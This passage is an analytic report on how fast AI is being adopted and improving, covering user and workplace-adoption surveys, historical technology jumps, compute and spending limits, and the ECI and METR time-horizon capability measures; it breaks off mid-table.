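The estimated ceiling is about 955 million users, and the fitted curve reaches about 945 million in September 2026. But ChatGPT passed a billion at the end of August and had 1.2 billion by the autumn. The same calculation using October 2024, December 2024 and February 2025 (250, 300 and 400 million) gives no ceiling, because growth was speeding up then.

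OpenAI also misjudged ChatGPT's growth, but by overestimating it. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), citing The Information, reported that ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, after growth slowed in autumn 2025 amid a backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition. ChatGPT added about 200 million weekly users from October 2025 to the end of August 2026, then another 200 million in roughly two months. Over the full year to autumn 2026, its users still grew only about 1.5x, compared with 3.2x the year before.

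The ceiling on adoption can also change. Electricity reached 68% of American homes in 1930 and was still at 68% in 1935, so a curve fitted in the Depression would have levelled off near 70%. Public money then paid for power lines to farms, which raised the ceiling. An AI assistant that can only answer questions has a smaller possible market than one that can also book a trip or file a tax return, so a curve fitted to the number of people using the first won't predict the ceiling for the second.

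Total use across the whole market is even harder to measure. Google reports a billion users of its Gemini app and Meta reports more than a billion of Meta AI, but both figures are monthly, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, so they include people who open the app only once a month. Many people also use more than one assistant, so adding the three figures would count them more than once.

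### Eighteen per cent, 41% or 78%

At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen (2026) compared the three surveys behind these figures in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and attributed most of the difference to what each survey counts.

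The Census Bureau's survey counts each firm equally, and 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives weights firms by number of employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but provide 56% of jobs. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the Census method would give an adoption rate of 0.9% and the Atlanta Fed's would give 56%. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers about themselves, and a worker at a firm that has adopted AI may never use it.

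The wording of the question matters nearly as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which could leave out a bakery that used it to write advertisements. The question now covers any business function. Under the old wording, 9.7% of firms reported using AI in the late summer of 2025, according to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*. Among manufacturers, reported adoption was 159% higher under the new wording than under the old. A chart that joined the two series without noting the change would show a sharp acceleration, most of it caused by the new wording.

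The old series also misled people in the opposite direction, by suggesting that adoption had stalled. ITPro reported that AI use among large firms had fallen from almost 14% to 12% over the summer of 2025. That November, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cited further signs of a stall, including a survey by Jon Hartley and colleagues in which workplace use fell from 46% in June to 37% in September.

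Use at work has since risen faster. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of employed adults using generative AI at work rose by 4.1 percentage points in a year, from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 37.4% in the third quarter of 2025. It then rose by 7.8 points in three quarters, to 45.2%. Adoption did accelerate, but part of the contrast comes from an unusually high first reading, since the share was only 31.0% in the fourth quarter of 2024.

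Measured growth in daily use at work can depend heavily on the starting month. Mint, citing the tracker by Bick and his colleagues, reported almost no growth between August 2024 and August 2025, from 12.1% to 12.6%. Allen compared November with November and found a rise of about a third, from roughly 9% to 12%.

Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that the share of working-age American adults who use generative AI for any purpose rose steadily, from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The share rose 9.9 points both in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Because the second rise started from a larger base, proportional growth fell from 22% to 19%. Steady point gains with falling proportional growth are typical of the middle of an S-curve. From 61.8%,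 the number of users can grow to at most about 1.6 times its current level unless the population grows.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many people or firms use AI, and depth is how much they use it. Researchers measure depth in hours, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) or tasks that people hand over completely. Breadth is well advanced in rich countries, and most of the remaining growth can come from depth.

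According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of American workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours in which workers had help from AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period. The share of hours could still grow about 16x before reaching 100%, while the share of weekly users could grow only about 2.6x. So far, the rise in assisted hours has come mostly from new users. Weekly users grew 1.39x and assisted hours 1.54x, so assisted hours per user grew by only about 10% in nearly two years.

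Other surveys find the same shallow use. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), but the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for under 3% of job tasks. In a survey of some 6,000 executives in four countries, reported in Japan by @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% said their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of the small businesses it surveyed in August 2026 used AI, but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Those businesses were alumni of a Goldman training programme, so even 15% may be high for small firms in general.

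The gap between heavy and typical users has widened among OpenAI's business customers. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranked these customers by the tokens its models produced per active user. The top tenth produced 2.6 times as many as a typical customer in January and 8.3 times as many in June. Much of this comes from agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs on their own. OpenAI's agent Codex produced 64% of business customers' tokens in June. Tokens are a loose measure of depth of use, since an agent that repeats steps without making progress still produces many of them, and OpenAI, which sells them, has an interest in calling them useful work. In the same report, weekly Codex users grew 108x in legal departments since February and 5x in engineering. Much of that difference is probably because so few lawyers were using Codex in February.

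Claude's usage records show that the range of work people use it for is levelling off, while they delegate more of the work to it. Anthropic matches a sample of conversations to a government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. In one report it found that 49% of jobs had already seen at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude, and Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that this share had barely changed by February. New users were bringing simpler, everyday requests. In Anthropic's 2025 data, the share of conversations in which the user delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that sessions increasingly consisted of long jobs for agents. To produce a blog post, the median user of the chat products went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median user of Claude Code, Anthropic's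 agent for programmers, wrote a single prompt. These figures cover only Claude's users, who are far more likely than other workers to be programmers.

Agents also remove the ceiling of 100% of working hours, since one person can run several at once. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents the company's staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Attention became the new limit, because even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. How much further depth can grow depends on how much of that output people are willing to leave unread.

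### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made slow diffusion the centre of a whole view of AI, in an essay that became the best-known alternative to forecasts of imminent superintelligence, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label allows for enormous effects. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

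1. A new AI method changes nothing until someone turns it into a product, people adopt the product, and organisations and laws adapt to it.
2. Each of these stages has its own speed limit. People take time to learn, firms take longer to reorganise, and regulators have good reason to be slow where mistakes can kill.
3. Most of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a more capable system does not remove them.
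4. Transformative effects will therefore take decades, even if capabilities keep improving quickly.

One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After failures like that, hospitals test the next tool for longer.

A September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. The guide also criticizes the popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. It says growth slowed sharply once the curious had tried ChatGPT, which took another year to reach 200 million. This was a poor example even then, because ChatGPT had around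 700 million weekly users by July 2025, two months before the guide came out. The guide's point about depth of use is better supported, as the 6.3% of work hours shows.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) claims the opposite, that AI has spread faster than any other technology in human history. That is at least plausible for the share of people who use it. Generative AI went from a research curiosity to being used by 62% of working-age Americans in under four years, while home computers took sixteen years to go from 8% to 51% of households. But electricity required wiring and a computer cost at least a month's wages, whereas anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT for free. Much of AI's speed is due to the internet and smartphones, which nearly everyone already had.

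The more serious replies concern the third step. People who expect rapid diffusion argue that very capable systems could get round the usual barriers by adapting to each organisation, fixing their own deployment problems and learning on the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets this against the view that approval, liability and organisational change will delay adoption however capable the systems are, and calls the current evidence mixed. Firms regularly absorb new employees, who also have to learn how the firm works. Surveys of today's tools can't settle whether firms could take on AI in the same way.

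*Lab vs. Life* disputes a different assumption, that progress in the early stages needs feedback from the later ones. Waymo's self-driving cars are the product of twenty years of work, because engineers have to test every improvement on real roads. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. If AI research is more like driving, slow adoption will hold back capabilities too, but if it is more like chess, laboratories can make rapid progress while the rest of the economy is still learning to use AI. Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project also makes self-improvement a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot overcome bottlenecks outside the system, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

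### When use and capability part ways

Narayanan and Kapoor insist that their thesis is about the speed of AI's impacts, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to it. Conversely, adoption data can't show whether the models are improving faster than before. They can show that people want AI, how far it has spread and how long people take to use what it can do.

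Adoption of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, has at times lagged behind their capability and at other times risen faster than it. OpenAI released the first of these models in late 2024, and they were a large advance on hard problems, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 introduced a switch that automatically chose a thinking model when a question seemed to need one. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a gain in usability more than a leap in capability, so most of this rise came from the automatic switch.

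National averages are especially likely to miss a take-off, because the feedback loop that would drive one involves few people. About 160 million Americans have jobs. If 10,000 researchers at AI companies handed all their work to agents tomorrow, the share of workers who use AI would not change, because these researchers already use it, and the share of work hours with help from AI would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

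## How often do technology trends speed up, and what does it take to keep one going?

Revenue and user numbers measure demand. Engineers have left records of what their machines could do, such as how fast a ship crossed the Atlantic, and some go back centuries. These records give a base rate for sudden technical progress.

### Jumps worth a century

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looks for inventions that put a technology far ahead of its earlier trend. The researchers began with suspected cases and chose measures for each. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, one measure was the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. They ended up with 38 trends.

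The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 units and rises by 2 units a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the invention came 95 years early. The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. If the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out, they also called the jump robust.

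Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had a large one. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these. Grace (2020), who led the write-up, went through the ten and found several kinds of cause:

- **A threshold in something else.** Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903 but couldn't cross the Atlantic. Once one had the range to do it non-stop, in 1919, sixteen years of gains in speed entered the record at once, and the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's.
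- **New physics and a great deal of money.** Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, after a project that cost some $23 billion in 2018 dollars.
- **Somebody wanted an extreme machine.** The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and its owners never filled its holds. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile, mainly to frighten Parisians.

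Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as ship size, than in other measures. The 16 single-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. By analogy, a score on one AI benchmark is more likely to jump than an index built from many. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection jumped even ten years ahead of trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead stands out, and AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular, was only a few years ahead in image recognition.

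AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to have jumps, so 32% is best read as a rough upper bound for technology in general. That figure also counts jumps at any point in a trend's history. The average rate of large, robust jumps was about 0.1% per trend per year.

However, measuring jumps in years suits slow trends better than fast ones. The time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR data used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). A ten-year jump in that trend would be about 17 doublings at once, or a gain of about 145,000x. AI could accelerate dramatically without producing a jump by this definition, so the rarity of such jumps is weak evidence against a take-off.

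### A jump or a new slope

After a one-off jump, growth can return to its old rate or stop. Apparently, no one built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for forty years. The Egyptians raised the height record for structures from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

A take-off requires a lasting change in slope, and the collection has some of those too. The highest temperature at which a material could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The peak brightness of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. Book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, although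 there was no clear jump in production when the press arrived.

In a quick look at the 38 trends, Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15. If each record covered a century, which is a convenient guess, a trend would have had less than a 1% chance of such a change in any given two years. That is a low starting probability for the claim that the rate of AI progress has just changed sharply.

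In 14 of those 15 trends, a change of slope coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump may therefore be a sign of more fast progress to come, though she says someone should check this before relying on it. A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps come with a change of slope, but the 14 out of 15 is how often changes of slope came with a jump. Of the 20 trends with any jump, 14 had one that coincided with a change of slope, which is still a high share. But those 20 trends had 88 jumps between them, and faster progress may not have followed many of these.

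How far ahead of trend a technology appears also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The Great Eastern was about 400 years early against an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years early against the superexponential curve that British warships had been following, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Ship size did not stay on that curve, and Grace's impression is that not much happened for a while.

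### How steady are exponential trends?

Costs give a more systematic record than famous inventions do. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, 2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies and used hindcasting to test six proposed laws for predicting costs. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts for later years with what happened. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, was the most accurate. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was nearly as accurate.

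Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors grew in a regular way as the horizon lengthened. The square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by 2.5% a year, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the logarithmic error.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained such errors with a random walk with drift, which they tested on 53 technologies. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, if the shocks have standard deviation *σ* and a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes, the forecast *τ* years ahead has an error with variance

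*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from the accumulation of future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, and it grows faster because the same error is repeated in every year of the forecast. With five yearly changes to estimate from and shocks of about 10%, the typical error is around 12% after one year and a factor of 1.7 after ten. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that are correlated from year to year, which make the errors larger if good years tend to follow good years.

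In a random walk, the gain from a lucky year carries into every later year, so the trend does not return to its old line. Two lucky years in a row look like a steeper slope, even though the underlying rate has not changed. A short burst of fast AI progress is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears on a chart.

These studies found trends that were steady for decades, but progress may still depend on production rather than on time alone. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, as in Wright's law, and production doubles every two years. Cost then falls 20% every two years, which is the kind of steady decline Moore's law predicts. If production slows to one doubling every four years, cost takes four years to fall 20%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar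 amount, so it is hard to tell from past data which one is right. Their predictions would differ only if production stopped growing at a steady exponential rate.

Long trends also depend on a supply of new methods. *The real cost of sequencing* attributes decades of exponential progress in computer hardware to a series of overlapping S-curves, with one innovation picking up as another levelled off. AI may have gone through one such shift. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a disappointment in early 2025 despite its size, and GPT-5 used less pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. More of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, the second stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to write code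 and solve science problems.

### Why a constant growth rate can need more and more effort

Moore's law in its original sense, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, looks like the model of a steady trend. The effort behind it was anything but steady. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

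The growth rate stayed about the same, but the doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity fell 6.8% a year, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the growth rate steady. With as few researchers as in the early 1970s, a doubling would take 36 years at today's productivity.

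Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries and inside individual firms. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add far more transistors than the first, and it is odd to expect that to take the same effort. This is a fair point about what to call the decline, but it doesn't change how many researchers a chip company has to hire.

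AI progress that follows a straight line on a log chart may depend on inputs that are growing very fast, and the line could bend downward once those inputs stop growing.

### What goes into AI

The main input is compute, the computing power that companies use to build and run models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train a frontier language model has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x). It puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. There is little data on closed models after early 2025, though, and the trend may already have weakened. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a fifth of Grok 4's total.

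The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The total stock of chips about tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's data centres went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

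Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The biggest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. Chip performance per dollar has also risen 49% a year since 2023, so 70% more money buys about 2.5x as much new computing power as the year before.

Research staff are harder to track, partly because AI agents now do some of the work. The nearest recent measure is how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. Valued at OpenAI's public prices, this use has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That pace can't last long, because OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and even if the agents had started at a thousandth of that, ten more doublings would use up the whole budget. Human staff can't grow nearly as fast. If there were 10,000 AI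 researchers and their number doubled every year, there would be about 10 million in ten years, more than the roughly nine million researchers in all fields today.

### When the inputs meet a limit

The table extends each trend until it reaches a limit on chips, power or money. Some of the limits are arbitrary, but the trends grow so fast that doubling a limit usually delays reaching it by only a year or so.

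| Input | Growth a year | Limit | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a training run | 1.4x | Nine months | About 2027 |
| Compute in one training run | 5x | Largest single data centre | Early 2028 |
| Power for all AI chips | About 2x | 100 gigawatts | 2029 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of AI chips | 1.3x to 1.6x | All of them | 2029 to 2031 |
| AI capital spending | 1.7x | 5% of world output | Early 2030 |

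The first row is an estimate by Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. A training run of more than about nine months is a poor use of money, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Increases in run length have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute. If runs stop getting longer, the growth rate falls from 5x to about 3.6x unless companies add chips faster.

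For the second row, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips. At that rate, the largest known data centre, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, could do about 7.5 × 10²⁷ operations in the same time. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. If training runs kept growing 5x a year from Grok 4, they would reach the limit of what the largest site could handle in early 2028. Companies can get round this limit by training across several sites. The largest site's capacity may also grow more slowly than it has recently. At the recent pace it would reach 6 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, but Meta's planned Hyperion centre is due to have 3.7 million by then.

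The power row starts from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), which put the power use of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January. OpenAI's figures imply that a given amount of computing takes about a quarter less power each year, so if total computing capacity grows 2.5x to 3x a year, its power use roughly doubles annually. American power stations generate about 500 gigawatts on average, so 100 gigawatts would be a fifth of their output. At that rate, the world's AI chips would use the full 500 gigawatts in late 2031.

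OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip supply because they started with a small part of it, about 15% to 20% combined at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will hold all the world's compute by mid-2031. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, they will get there by mid-2029. In practice they would slow down well before that, since other companies need chips too.

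After that, their growth depends on how fast the world can make chips. For them to keep growing 4x a year while performance per dollar rises 1.49x a year, capital spending has to grow about 2.7x a year. Spending that starts at $1 trillion would have to exceed $7 trillion two years later. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically, which would be strong evidence of a take-off.

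Money may become tight sooner than the table suggests. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would need savings, borrowing or new investors to keep building.

### Could better research make up for slower growth in compute?

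Reaching one of these limits would not stop progress, but it could slow it. Even with flat capital spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and researchers could keep finding better methods with a fixed amount of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training compute about 3.5x as effective each year. Combined with 5x annual growth in compute, that is equivalent to increasing compute 17.5x a year. If compute growth fell to 2.5x a year, algorithms would have to improve 7x a year, double the current 3.5x, to maintain the same pace.

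Whitfill and colleagues instead expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute growth, because researchers need compute to run their experiments. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they project that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They project an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

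The evidence for this model is modest. Within two families of AI models, each trained with the same methods at different sizes, time horizon rose with compute about as predicted, with some levelling off at the top. More importantly, the model assumes that researchers' labour, human or AI, does not limit progress, which rules out a take-off driven by AI researchers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models limits on AI development, instead assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, but that more capable AI models also make research more productive, so progress can speed up even on a fixed supply of chips.

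Recent data give some support to the idea of better returns. Capability scores began rising faster in late 2024, after growth in new chip capacity had already slowed from its 2023 rate. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR has concluded that Anthropic develops its models about twice as fast as a year ago.

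But a small final training run can depend on many experiments, and Anthropic's total compute has been growing quickly. Its spending on compute was reportedly set to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. This rapid growth makes it hard to tell how much of the extra speed came from better research and how much from more chips. The answer will be clearer if compute growth slows near the end of the decade and AI keeps improving at the same pace.

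## Have AI capability scores risen faster since 2024?

Most benchmarks don't last long enough to show whether AI progress has sped up. Every model may score near zero on a new benchmark. A few years later, or sometimes months, the best models score near 100%, and their scores are too close to compare them. Two scales, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, cover a longer period.

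### How the ECI works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that each model *m* has a single ability *C*ₘ, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*_b (*C*ₘ − *D*_b))

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores shoot up once models reach that level.

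Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's ability at 1.60, GPT-4.5's at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, their predicted scores are 23%, 57% and 88%. Another step of about the same size, to 3.20, gives 97%. The steps in ability are nearly equal, but the gain in score falls from over 30 points to under 10, so anyone watching only this benchmark would think that progress had slowed sharply.

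Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume any trend over time. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the fit leaves the scale undetermined. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

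In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. A one-point lead means little because the scores can be uncertain by several points. Gemini 3 Pro, which led at the end of 2025 with 154, had an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success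 is 50%.

GPT-5's curve crossed 50%, or even odds of success, at 2 hours and 17 minutes (137 minutes) on METR's original set of tasks. If the odds halved each time the task length doubled, they would be 1 to 2 (a 33% chance) at 274 minutes and 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) at about 34 minutes. The 80% horizon on this hypothetical curve would therefore be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The smooth curve doesn't show how much a model's results vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

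The best models are now almost too capable for METR's test to measure. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, double that of the previous leader. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May, METR estimated a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

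METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The growth rate of the time horizon is more trustworthy than its level. If METR's testers took twice as long on every task as a typical expert would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the human completion times as uncertain. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.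 One untested possibility is that METR's more skilled testers took on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. By their formula, the time horizon grows by about 17% with each ECI point and doubles about every 4.5 points. A steady yearly rise in ECI therefore implies exponential growth in task length, and an accelerating rise implies faster than exponential growth.

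### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI compared how well a straight line and a line with one bend fit the best ECI score over time. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. The best-fitting bend was on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date (90% interval of 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18). In the same kind of analysis, the bend in METR's time horizon came in October 2024, and growth was about 40% faster afterwards.

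A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Epoch AI compared the two using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. These favoured the bend by factors of 13.5 and 5.7, which is decent but far from overwhelming evidence. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3x to 3.1x.

Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same thing, a 1.95x acceleration in April 2024, but they used largely the same benchmark scores, so their result is not a separate confirmation. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Their rule for reporting an acceleration required the pace to at least double, and the 1.95x found in the real data fell just short.

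METR's doubling times depend on which tasks are used as well as the period. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

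The doubling time gets shorter in the later periods with both sets of tasks, so the new tasks don't explain all of the speed-up, though they do make it look larger. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated how long the rest take.

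Doublings may also be easier on some parts of the scale than on others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

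Models crossed the easy stretch of the scale before growth was fastest, so that stretch doesn't explain the speed-up. The longest horizon rose from about 4 minutes when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 to about 30 minutes in October 2024, roughly three doublings in nineteen months. It then reached about 16 hours by April 2026, five doublings in about eighteen months on the harder part of the scale. If Fithian is right, correcting for difficulty makes the acceleration larger.

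### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's first analysis considered only a straight line and a line with one bend, so it couldn't distinguish a single change of pace from a pace that keeps rising. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves. In the formulas, *y* is the score and *t* is the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
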